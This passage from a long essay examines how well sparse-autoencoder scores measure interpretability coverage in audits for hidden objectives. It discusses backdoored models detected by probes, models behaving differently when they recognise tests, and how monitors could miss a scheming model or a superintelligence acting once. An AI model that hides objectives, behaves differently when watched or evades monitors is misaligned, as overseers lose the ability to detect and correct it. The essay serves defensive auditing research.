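Behavioural tests have much the same weakness. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) examines what happens when evaluators sample only a few answers to each prompt, as standard safety benchmarks do. With at most three answers per prompt, about two-thirds of the prompts produced no failures, even for the model that failed more often. The failures were concentrated in a small set of prompts, and summaries by category made the models look broadly safe and similar. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 5% of the time, all three sampled answers will be harmless 86% of the time. With a hundred samples, that falls to 0.6%, but sampling more helps only if the benchmark includes the prompt.

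This comparison affects how auditors should use average coverage scores, though it doesn't make the scores any stronger. Suppose a behavioural test and an interpretability search would each find 60% of hidden objectives, and their misses are independent. If an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden objective, finding nothing with one method lowers it to about 4%, and finding nothing with both lowers it to about 1.7%. Nanda, too, values interpretability partly as a source of evidence that doesn't fail in the same places as other methods. But if both methods use the same prompts, both can miss an objective that none of those prompts triggers, and the second method may add very little.

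Interpretability can also make behavioural tests more informative. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) discussed Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. Simple steering, in which researchers push the activations in a chosen direction, worked better there than more complex methods. If auditors can make a model less likely to think it is being tested, its behaviour in the test should be a better guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Nanda's team no longer aims to reverse-engineer models completely, and now judges its work by results on proxy tasks connected to safety goals. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he recommended combining methods that each add some confidence, and described himself as a convert to probes, simple classifiers trained on activations.

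Probes can be useful for detecting a danger even if they cannot prove its absence. In the experiment with the year 2024, safety training did not remove the backdoor, but according to Barez and colleagues, a later study found that probes could predict with great accuracy whether the backdoor had been triggered. A developer could run such a probe while people use the model, without having to explain the rest of the network. The probe could respond when the trigger appeared, even if no auditor had thought to test for that trigger.

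One of the replies to Kovarik, discussing mechanistic anomaly detection, pointed out that an incomplete explanation can also serve as a monitor. A simple version would run the explanation alongside the model and raise an alarm whenever their predictions differ by at least 3.8 nats. With the mean divergence of 0.01 nats from the earlier example, at most one ordinary token in 380 would cause a false alarm. A lower mean divergence would reduce that maximum rate, but it would not limit how many dangers the monitor misses. If the explanation is an SAE reconstruction that carries the dangerous computation along with everything else, its predictions will match the model's and the monitor will not raise an alarm.

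The value of a monitor that misses some dangers depends on how many times the model must risk being caught. If the monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, a model that inserts vulnerabilities into ten programs has about a 0.1% chance of never being caught. Kovarik's superintelligence may need to act only once, which would give it a 50% chance.

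## The view that coverage should be weighted by its bearing on behaviour

Variance explained counts an error by its size, whatever the error does to the model's behaviour. If a small part of an activation can matter a great deal, an auditor could keep the idea of coverage but change how much each error counts. The auditor would first divide the activations into parts, such as directions at right angles to one another, or kinds of text. If v is the variance in a part, e the squared error there and w a weight for how much the part matters to the behaviour under audit, then

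weighted coverage = 1 − (sum of w × e) / (sum of w × v)

where both sums run over all the parts. Equal weights give ordinary variance explained.

Suppose three parts hold 90%, 9% and 1% of the variance, and an SAE explains 99% of the first, 90% of the second and 20% of the third. Its errors are then 0.9%, 0.9% and 0.8% of the total variance, and variance explained is 97.4%. Now suppose the smallest part records whether the model thinks anyone is watching it. The auditor gives that part a weight of 50 and the others a weight of 1:

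weighted coverage = 1 − (0.9 + 0.9 + 50 × 0.8) / (90 + 9 + 50 × 1) = 1 − 41.8 / 149 ≈ 72%

If a better SAE explained 90% of the smallest part, variance explained would rise only to 98.1%, but weighted coverage would rise to about 95%. An auditor would be much more likely to notice the change in weighted coverage.

No weight is the natural choice, though. With a weight of 10 instead of 50, the original SAE scores 91%, and with a weight of 1,000 it scores 27%. A weighted score is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports the weights and the reasons for them. Most published work on weighting uses it to train SAEs, not to score audits, and the proposals differ mainly in what they weight most heavily.

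### Effect on the model's output

Gao and colleagues noted that an SAE with any reconstruction error may miss the features most relevant to behaviour, so they also measured how the reconstruction changed the model's predictions. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to reduce that change, measured as KL divergence from the original predictions, while keeping few features active. They put the SAE's output into GPT-2 small, ran the remaining layers, and updated only the SAE.

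For small errors, the KL divergence is approximately a weighted sum of squared errors, with the largest weights on the directions that most affect the predictions. Nobody has to choose these weights by hand. In the earlier toy case, the SAE had room for one feature and kept the first two numbers because they were larger. If only the sign of the third number affected the next word, an SAE trained on KL divergence would keep the third number instead.

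When spliced into the model, these end-to-end SAEs raised its loss by less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs with the same number of active features. For a loss increase of about 0.14 nats, an end-to-end SAE needed 28 active features per token, compared with 69 for an ordinary SAE.

Braun and colleagues also found a direction that accounts for a lot of variance but has very little effect on the model's output. In layer 10 of GPT-2 small, they took the direction along which activations vary most and, at every position except the first, replaced each activation's component along it with the component from another input. The KL divergence from the original predictions was only 0.01, lower than for the same swap along any of the next 29 directions. An ordinary SAE had a cluster of 593 features related to this direction, while an SAE trained partly to preserve the model's output had two features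 in the same region. The second SAE reproduced the direction well only at the first position, where activations are very large.

An end-to-end SAE, trained on the output alone, may describe a computation that the model doesn't normally perform, which is a drawback for audits. It changed the later layers' activations much more than an ordinary SAE did, even when the predictions were about equally good. Two training runs with different random seeds also produced quite different features, so many sets of features can apparently lead to the same predictions. Braun and colleagues largely fixed these problems by also penalising squared errors in later layers. The resulting SAE needed 37 active features to achieve a slightly smaller increase in loss when spliced into the model, and its features were consistent between runs.

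End-to-end training takes a lot of compute, but Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, obtained similar gains by adding KL divergence to the training objective only for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the increase in loss from splicing the SAE into the model by 20–50%. Several other corrections gave similar gains, and combining them added little. A tiny adjustment restricted to two directions captured more than half of the benefit. Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAEs share a common error that is easy to correct. If so, a much better score on the model's output may come from fixing that error rather than from finding concepts the dictionary had missed. Results on tests of practical usefulness were mixed.

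Another approach uses gradients, which estimate how much a small change in an activation would change the output. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, argue that ordinary training tends to neglect features with small activations but a strong influence on the output. Their SAEs also use gradients to choose which features to keep. In a simple version, a feature with an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.01 would score 0.05, while one with an activation of 1 and a gradient of 2 would score 2 and take priority. Their reconstructions preserved the model's performance better at the same sparsity, and their features steered the model more effectively on average.

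A loss can also be reweighted to track feature recovery rather than behaviour. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that reconstruction loss can differ from a measure of how well an SAE recovers the model's true underlying features, unless those features are extremely sparse. It reweights the loss to bring the two closer. A dictionary that recovered every true feature would be very useful in an audit, but these weights do not favour dangerous features over harmless ones.

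Methods based on the output have a similar limitation. Braun and colleagues define a feature as important if it helps to explain the network's behaviour on its training distribution. A mechanism that acts on one token in a million therefore gets very little weight, however much it matters on that token. An auditor could instead measure the error on particular outputs. In the earlier example, making a harmful continuation ten times less likely produced almost no KL divergence, but it lowered the continuation's log probability by 2.3 nats, so a score based on log probability would show a large error. The auditor would have to know which continuations were harmful and test on inputs where the model might produce them.

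An auditor could also give extra weight to a region of the activation that seems especially closely tied to behaviour. One candidate is J-space, the part made of a few directions that make the model more likely to output particular words, now or later.

### Subject matter and rare concepts

A dictionary of fixed size can't represent everything. O'Neill and colleagues cite work on Claude 3 Sonnet in which a 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model could list them all. They suggest that SAEs trained on broad data use most of their capacity for common, generic patterns.

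Researchers trained SAEs on activations from two of Google's Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers. They compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope, a public set trained on general text. The medical SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance and recovered more of the loss. Their features included ones for infectious mononucleosis and femur fractures, while Gemma Scope features active on the same kind of text included ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". Training only on medical text amounts to giving it a weight of 1 and all other text a weight of 0, so the improvement is evidence about medical text only.

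Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, looked for rare concepts within a subject. If a concept appears once in a billion tokens, an SAE trained on general text might need a billion features to capture it reliably. They instead started with a small sample of relevant text, retrieved similar text from a large corpus, and trained an existing SAE further on the results. For physics, they expanded a sample of 9,200 tokens into a training set of 13.9 million. The specialised SAE had features for more of the rare physics terms than one trained further on general text.

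An SAE can also learn the format of its training sample along with the subject. This apparently happened when Muhamed and colleagues trained an SAE repeatedly on the sample itself. The SAE improved on similar physics papers but got worse on physics text in another format. Some of the medical SAEs' gains might also have come from learning a format, since all their training examples had the same layout.

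Muhamed and colleagues found a practical benefit in a test on short biographies. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier relied heavily on gender, and its accuracy was only 24.4% on the group where it did worst. Removing gender-related features raised that figure to 76.0% with a general SAE and 88.5% with a specialised one. The difference nearly disappeared when the researchers then retrained the classifier, which brought the scores to 89.0% and 89.5%. They chose which features to remove by measuring each one's effect on predictions of gender, which was possible only because they already knew that gender was the problem.

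Muhamed and colleagues separately tried *tilted empirical risk minimisation*, a training method that gives more weight to the examples with the largest errors. If L is the SAE's ordinary training loss on one example, then

tilted loss = (1/t) × ln(mean of exp(t × L))

where the mean runs over the examples in a batch and t controls the tilt. When t is close to zero, the result is close to the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have an average loss of 2, but their tilted loss is about 3.7 at t = 1 and 4.9 at t = 10. Training on the tilted loss weights each example in proportion to exp(t × L), so even at t = 1 the worst of these four gets about 95% of the weight.

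In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with an extreme tilt had a lower maximum error than an ordinary one and reconstructed rare tokens better, though its average error was slightly higher. In physics, adding the tilt to a specialised SAE made rare terms a larger share of its features' vocabulary, while splicing the SAE into the model raised the loss by a similar amount in the usual range of sparsity. The tilted features were broader, which helped detect rare concepts but gave less precise control over them. Tilting also requires more computation and can make training unstable.

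Tilted training doesn't require a list of dangerous topics in the data, because it gives more weight to whichever inputs the SAE reconstructs worst. But those inputs may be harmless, such as strings of unusual symbols. A dangerous mechanism that accounts for little variance would produce only a small squared error even if the SAE missed it completely, so tilting would not favour it. When the tilt parameter t is very large, the loss depends only on the worst-reconstructed input in the batch, like the worst-case measures that some researchers would use instead of averages.

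### Separate scores for high-stakes inputs

Some contexts matter more than others, regardless of their subject. O'Neill and colleagues cite an earlier finding that SAEs trained on the kind of text used for pretraining missed the features behind a chat model's refusals, while SAEs trained on chats found them. An auditor who cared about refusals could learn more from a score measured on chats than from one measured on web pages.

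The simplest way to weight by context is to report a separate score for each context. Suppose 1% of the test tokens come from tasks in which a model has access to a company's servers. If splicing raises the loss by 1 nat on those tokens and 0.02 nats elsewhere, the overall average is about 0.03 nats. An auditor who saw only the average would have no reason to suspect that the explanation failed on the server tasks. Testing those tasks directly also takes fewer tokens, since a random sample would need 100 million tokens to include a million from them.

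Separate scores do not show whether the explanations fit together. A commenter on Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay in favour of trying to understand models fully, asked whether researchers might explain a model on every small region of its data and still have no explanation that holds for all of it. This could matter if a model wrote itself a note in one context and acted on it in another. An auditor might have an accurate explanation for each context and still miss the plan connecting the two.

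### Usefulness on safety tasks

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains why Nanda's team replaced reconstruction scores with proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that track progress towards a larger safety goal. Examples include finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model and predicting which prompt change will stop an unwanted behaviour. A task is a good proxy only if succeeding at it should make researchers think they are closer to the larger goal.

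The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and improved loss recovered at a given level of sparsity, but later judged that it would have made faster progress by using proxy tasks. Nobody could say what a lower but still non-zero error meant, or how low it had to be. The team learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on SAE features would work better on new kinds of data, and found it mostly false. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explicitly rejects reducing approximation error as a proxy task because it sees no clear safety goal that this corresponds to.

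The team's main example is the work on evaluation awareness already mentioned. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time, largely because it recognised the tests. Researchers found a direction associated with evaluation awareness by comparing a single pair of prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to explain any particular share of the model to get this result. The result would not hold if the subtraction itself caused the misbehaviour, a possibility that Google DeepMind considers unlikely here but worth checking.

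This approach replaces the weighted formula with a direct test of usefulness. It produces no coverage percentage and can leave much of the model unexplained. Google DeepMind is comfortable with strategies that either ignore or bound a model's long tail of messy heuristics. These are very different for an audit, because bounding the tail would mean showing that it can't do serious harm, whereas ignoring it amounts to giving it a weight of zero.

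A proxy task can also stop being a good proxy. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model reasons openly about lying. Such a detector could do extremely well on a benchmark but fail to catch strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for such failures, but researchers cannot tell from this advice when a proxy has stopped tracking the real goal. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

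Some critics think the pragmatic approach would change which research continues. Methods that use a model's internals often take more work than prompting, and if researchers keep only the ones that beat prompting on a task, they may discard methods that teach them more about the model. One critic replied to Google DeepMind's post by arguing that asking in advance how research will have an impact steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the effects of theirs. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights, but argues that too many researchers in the field already prefer it, so the next researcher should probably choose more practical work.

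*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* makes the fullest published case for the other side. Gao, also first author of the work on GPT-4's dictionary, argues that understanding is most valuable when several explanations fit a model's outward behaviour, as they might if it were scheming. Researchers who know why a safety method works are also more likely to know when it will stop working on a different kind of model. Gao thinks the field can measure progress towards full understanding with tests like causal scrubbing and simulated features. But every existing technique scores zero on the strongest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker versions for now.

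One commenter replied that full understanding is probably impossible, because answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidated the answer. Another thought that the ambitious approach could be more robust in the long run. Developers who optimise a model against a signal from its internals may teach it to hide whatever produces that signal, whereas a deeper understanding might let them correct the underlying problem. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a response to both essays, credits the pragmatic side with grounding research in actual behaviour and data, but argues that each side misses something.

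For an audit, proxy tasks have one clear advantage over coverage scores. If a method finds the hidden goal in nine out of ten test models, the auditor has a direct estimate of how often the search succeeds, at least for goals of that kind. The ambitious side's strongest point is about other kinds of goals, for which no test models exist.

### Whether the weights presuppose the answer

The main objection to weighting is that to choose the weights, an auditor needs to know where the danger is. If the auditor in the opening example gave the weight of 50 to the largest part instead of the smallest, the SAE would score 99.0%, higher than its unweighted score. A developer who wanted a good result could choose such weights on purpose, so the auditor should set the weights before seeing any scores.

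The same difficulty affects specialised SAEs. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that an unrepresentative initial sample may produce an SAE that misses relevant concepts. They suggest that their method could be used to detect deception, but a sample of deceptive text would consist of deception that people had already recognised, and the retrieved text would resemble it. Proxy tasks involve a similar choice, because researchers have to decide which failures to build into them.

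One reply is to use several weightings at once. Giving the weight of 50 to each part of the example in turn produces scores of 99.0%, 91.4% and 72%. The lowest score reveals the weakness even if nobody knows beforehand which part is dangerous. Reporting the unweighted score for each part would also reveal it, and would let readers apply their own weights. However, both methods work only if the division into parts separates the dangerous mechanism from everything else. If the mechanism held 0.01% of the total variance and lay within the largest part, missing it completely would lower that part's score by only about 0.01 percentage points.

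Auditors might also need only broad categories. They can list deception, sabotage and attempts to avoid oversight as concerns without knowing how a model would carry them out. The work on biographies gives this some support, since five examples were enough to retrieve eight million tokens of useful training text. But the examples only helped to build the dictionary, and the researchers still needed to know about the problem with gender to choose which features to remove.

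The third reply is that auditors should also search without weights. Google DeepMind still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, and notes that they have helped researchers extract a hidden goal and find out how models represent which people and places they know about. The team thinks researchers who already know what they want to study usually do better by building a dataset for it. An auditor could likewise use weighted scores and targeted tests for known concerns, and a general dictionary to look for others.

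The general dictionary should probably be trained separately, because weighted training can drop low-weight features altogether. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy network that had to pass 32 features through a layer of eight numbers. Each feature's error was weighted 10% less than the previous feature's. The trained network represented 22 features well and dropped the ten with the lowest weights entirely, rather than losing accuracy gradually as the weights fell. The dropped features had weights of up to about a tenth of the highest. If training on risk weights affected an SAE's dictionary in the same way, an auditor who later searched that dictionary for unexpected dangers would not find the dropped concepts.

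The value of the extra search depends on how much of the danger lies outside the chosen categories. Suppose the auditor begins with a 10% suspicion of a hidden objective, and any such objective has a 70% chance of belonging to a category on the list. If the weighted search would find 99% of the listed objectives and none of the others, finding nothing lowers the suspicion to 3.3%. Improving that search to find every listed objective would lower it only to 3.2%. Adding an unweighted search that found 30% of the other objectives would instead lower it to 2.4%.

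## Whether the scores report the coverage they appear to report

Auditors need to measure an SAE's errors before they can weight them, and the standard scores can be inaccurate measures. One direction in the activations can dominate variance explained. A very damaging baseline can push loss recovered close to 100%. An SAE can also reconstruct activations well with features the network does not use.

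### One dominant direction

On a few tokens, many language models produce enormous activation vectors that get their size from just a few entries. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found individual activations 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these massive activations occur at only two positions in the vector, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly change with the text. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), they emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction.

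Massive activations give later layers almost no information about the text, but the model needs them. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes evidence that setting them to zero severely damages a model, while replacing them with their average over many inputs does little harm. They act as a constant and draw the model's attention to the tokens that carry them.

Activations that contain these huge values lie far from the average, all in nearly the same direction. That direction, the first principal component, then holds most of the variance. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, its share ranged from about 70% to 99.9%. If w is this share, the fraction of variance unexplained splits into two parts:

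FVU = w × (FVU along the main direction) + (1 − w) × (FVU outside it)

The SAEs reconstructed the main direction almost perfectly, and errors along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term gives

FVU outside the main direction ≈ FVU × 1 / (1 − w)

In the toy case from the beginning, the FVU was 1/26 and the factor is 26. Their product is 100%, because the SAE missed the third number completely.

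For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.888% and the measured factor is about 890. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance overall and left 33.0% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Across nine models, the formula was accurate to within 0.2%. Six of them show how much the factor varies:

| Model | Variance in main direction | Variance explained | Variance explained outside main direction | Factor |
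|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% | 890 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 71.6% | 22 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 79.2% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78.3% | 3.3 |

Qwen's SAEs have the highest ordinary variance explained but the lowest outside the main direction. Gemma-2-9B's SAEs have the lowest ordinary variance explained, yet they explain more of the variance outside that direction than the SAEs for Qwen, Llama or Pythia-6.9B. Ranking the models' coverage by ordinary variance explained would therefore get the order badly wrong.

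This matters because the rest of the activation holds information worth explaining. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers to recognise features such as sentiment and news topic from Qwen's activations. Average accuracy was 86.2% with the whole activation, 86.3% without the main direction and 38.7% with the main direction alone. But fixing every activation's position along the main direction at the overall average raised Qwen's loss from 2.58 to 8.44 nats. An SAE therefore deserves some credit for reproducing that direction, but under the ordinary score, doing so earns nearly all the available credit.

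Delisle and Tan also propose a correction to the SAE itself, called bypass. They subtract each activation's component along the main direction, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back before putting the reconstruction into the model. In Qwen, this reduced the unexplained share of the remaining variance from 33.0% to 21.8% and the splice cost from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. In the other models, the unexplained share fell by only 0.8–4.9% of its previous value.

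Some of the gain comes from freeing up features. In ordinary SAEs for three of the models, about 63 of the 64 features active on tokens with very large activations pointed at least slightly along the main direction. Bypass stores one extra number per token, but in Qwen an SAE with 63 features plus that number kept 99.4% of the improvement.

#### Misleading importance rankings

The dominant direction also distorts rankings of features by importance, which an auditor might use to decide what to inspect. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero. They compared SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

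An SAE can represent a single direction with many different sets of features. Suppose an activation is (12, 0), where the first number measures the main direction. The feature (1, 0) with a strength of 12 reproduces it. So do the features (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a strength of 10, because their second numbers cancel. Another training run might settle on a different pair. If a researcher sets one of the pair to zero, the reconstruction becomes (6, 8) or (6, −8), with a large second number where the original had 0. The loss then jumps, which makes the feature look important.

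In four models, removing only the part of each top feature that lay outside the main direction reproduced 88–100% of the total rise in loss, as this explanation predicts. A simple remedy for an existing SAE is to leave features with even slight alignment to the main direction out of the ranking. When the researchers did this, at least 77.5% of the top 50 features had a counterpart in another run.

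A small penalty on feature strengths also worked. In GPT-2, it raised the proportion of top features with a counterpart from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Variance explained was therefore almost the same whether or not an SAE's most important features were accidents of training.

#### Where the effect is weak

The distortion depends on the model, the layer and the choice of tokens. At the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, the main direction holds only 11% of the variance. Leaving out the first token almost removes the problem in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the main direction still holds 99.7% of the variance.

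Delisle and Tan found that public dictionaries also vary in how much the FVU outside the main direction exceeds the total FVU. The FVU outside that direction was typically 2–5% higher than the total in Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2. It was about twice the total in Gemma Scope 2, a newer set from Google, and about 99 times the total in Qwen Scope.

Much of this comes from how researchers prepare the activations. OpenAI's method rescales every activation to the same length. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the factor was 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the originals. Qwen Scope's training data excluded extreme activations. When Delisle and Tan also removed about 0.8% of tokens from the test data, the factor fell to about 1.03 at the early and middle layers.

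Scores without the distortion are much less impressive. The Llama Scope dictionaries in the comparison explained only 58–68% of the variance.

Leaving tokens out of a score can also hide what happens on them. Delisle and Tan trained an SAE for GPT-2 without the tokens that had the largest activations. This SAE did slightly better than an ordinary SAE on the remaining tokens. But when they put its reconstructions of all tokens into the model, the loss was 5.32 nats, compared with 4.11 for the ordinary SAE.

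A better formula repairs this fault. Anyone with the activations and an existing SAE can calculate the variance explained outside the main direction, which amounts to weighted coverage with zero weight on that direction. This score is worth reporting alongside the ordinary one, since neither replaces the other. In one experiment on Qwen, the researchers rescaled the activations to make the variance more equal across directions before training the SAE. The error outside the main direction fell by 39.4%, but the total error rose to 2.4 times its previous value. Someone judging by total error alone would have rejected the SAE that did better on most of the activation's content.

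The corrected score still weights the remaining directions by their variance. If one of them accounts for most of the remaining variance, the same problem occurs on a smaller scale.

### The baseline in loss recovered

The usual baseline for loss recovered sets the residual stream to zero, which is extreme because it deletes everything the model has computed about the text so far. Guessing evenly among 100,000 tokens gives a loss of ln 100,000, or about 11.5 nats. A model without its residual stream can do worse than that, because it may assign high probability to wrong tokens. Zeroing also removes the massive activations, which raises the loss a lot for reasons that have little to do with the text.

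A poor reconstruction looks good next to such a baseline. One researcher guessed that GPT-2 would probably recover 90% of GPT-4's loss on this scale, though GPT-2 has only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's abilities.

The choice of baseline doesn't distort comparisons between SAEs at the same point in the same model, since it rescales all the scores in the same way. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the zero baseline, which is good enough for comparing SAE designs at one layer of a small model. But a score of 98% doesn't mean that the SAE has captured 98% of the model. Replacing activations with their average is a milder baseline, but it also deletes far more than any reasonable explanation would.

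#### Converting loss into training compute

For a more natural scale, Gao and colleagues converted the loss, as described earlier, into the compute needed to train a model with the same loss. Their 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to the zero baseline. But when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute.

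The conversion relies on a scaling law, a curve that relates a model's loss to its training compute. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), which uses the method to measure the harm from repeating training data, writes it as

L(C) = E + K × C^(−γ)

Here C is the compute, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, K sets the scale and γ controls how fast the loss falls. Solving for C and dividing by the compute of the original model gives

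compute share = ((original loss − E) / (loss with reconstruction − E))^(1/γ)

Suppose E is 1.7 nats, γ is 0.15, and an SAE raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.1 nats. The compute share is (0.3 / 0.4)^(1/0.15), or about 15%. With a baseline loss of 12 nats, loss recovered would be 99%. The two numbers differ so much because, at low losses, a large increase in compute reduces the loss only slightly. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, loss increases of only 2–4% corresponded to losing roughly 19–33% of the compute.

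Bushnaq used this measure to argue that the SAEs of the time reconstructed activations very badly. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs at a single layer usually left a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying circuits made of SAE features would require inserting SAEs at several layers, which could do more damage. He thought many people outside the field did not realise this because papers report losses on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 nats is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, although both are half a nat.

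OpenAI's 10% was the best figure he knew of. He could not rule out better ones because he found most papers' scores hard to convert. Still, he would have been surprised by 50% for any model that was not tiny, and he guessed that most SAEs were at 1–10% or worse.

Delisle and Tan (2026) reported losses that allow a rough newer estimate. Their ordinary SAE for Pythia-6.9B raised the model's loss from 2.97 to 3.20 nats. On the same text, the much smaller Pythia-1.4B had a loss of 3.19 nats without an SAE. Both models were trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their size. With the SAE, the larger model therefore performed slightly worse than a model trained with about a fifth of the compute.

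That SAE explained 98.7% of the variance, and with a baseline loss of 12 nats it would have recovered about 97% of the loss. Bypass lowered the loss to 3.18 nats, slightly better than the smaller model's. These were small SAEs trained on five million tokens of Wikipedia text, so the comparison is weak evidence of the best that researchers could achieve. But it shows that an SAE can score 97–99% on these measures and still lose most of the benefit of a model's size.

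#### Objections to the compute scale

Scaling laws are hard to estimate precisely. If E in the example were 1.5 nats instead of 1.7, the compute share would be 30% instead of 15%. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* fitted its three constants to six training runs, which it describes as barely enough to determine them. Calculating a compute share also requires smaller models from the same family. One reply was that many families already include them, and that training them takes little compute compared with training the large model.

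A researcher who had worked on SAEs objected that the results would not transfer between parts of a network, because replacing the output of an attention layer hardly affects the loss, while replacing the residual stream affects it a lot. The reply was that every reconstruction score has this problem, since different parts carry different amounts of information. The researcher accepted that the compute figure could be rescaled in the same way as loss recovered, but still saw it as a compute-intensive addition to loss recovered, not a replacement.

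Others doubted that the number mattered much. An SAE might be useful even if inserting it undoes the benefit of most of the model's training compute, and researchers could judge it by what it helps them do.

For an audit, the hardest problem is interpreting the compute share. A share of 10% does not mean that the SAE has captured 10% of the model's mechanisms. With the SAE inserted, the model might make slightly worse predictions everywhere or lose a few abilities completely, and the average loss could be the same in both cases. Bushnaq suggested that researchers spend time talking to the model in this state to find out how it is worse. Another participant in the discussion suggested comparing its performance on test questions by subject. An auditor would learn more from either method than from a single percentage.

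The compute share still depends on an average over tokens, so the trigger that occurs on one token in a million would change the share by far less than the uncertainty in the scaling law.

Reporting the original loss alongside the increase caused by splicing in the SAE's reconstruction removes the dependence on a baseline, and converting that increase to equivalent training compute puts the damage on a more meaningful scale. But neither change shows which abilities the SAE failed to preserve.

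### Good reconstruction without the right features

So far, the scores have been inaccurate measures of how much of the activation or the loss an SAE preserves. Even a correct score might be weak evidence that the SAE's features are the ones the network itself uses.

Both scores can reach 100% trivially. One way is to treat each of the network's own numbers as a feature, which reproduces every activation but makes none of them easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues point out another: a dictionary of unlimited size could hold a separate feature for every possible activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature, but it would have no structure. Real SAEs avoid both cases by limiting the size of the dictionary and the number of active features. Researchers have generally assumed that under those limits, an SAE needs roughly the right features to reconstruct well.

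#### A test with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this assumption on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and made each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some SAE feature was above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

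When all the true features were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67% of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, did so while recovering only 3 of the 3,200 true features.

An SAE can reconstruct activations from the wrong features. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE's features are (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Adding the first two SAE features, each with a strength of 0.71, gives (1, 0) to within rounding. Adding the first and third at the same strength gives (0, 1). Both reconstructions are right, but no SAE feature has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with either true feature. A strict limit on active features ought to help, because the SAE uses two here where one would do.

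The exception was the fourth kind of SAE, TopK, which recovered 99.9% of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to TopK's stricter rule, which fixes the number of active features for each activation, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the total across a batch.

In a more realistic version, the most common true features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

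The distribution of frequencies explains a lot of this. A feature's share of the variance is roughly proportional to how often it is active, so the most common 7–9% of features hold about 50–59% of the variance. The rarer half, 1,600 features, hold only about 0.7%, so an SAE could miss all of them and lose less than one percentage point of variance explained. If rare concepts in real models are distributed in a similar way, a high score is very weak evidence that an SAE has captured them.

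These results are limited because the artificial features were independent, while real features are often correlated. A score of 67% or 71% is also far below the 99.9% that the strongest argument for coverage requires, and the experiment does not show that an SAE with a fixed budget could reach 99.9% and still miss nearly everything.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four kinds of SAE on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features. There, SAEs that explained more variance usually matched the true features better, but variance explained was a poor guide to how many features an SAE had found. A TopK SAE that explained 89.7% of the variance had an average similarity of 0.64 between each true feature and its closest match. For a BatchTopK SAE that explained 89.1%, the average was 0.49.

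#### Random baselines on a real model

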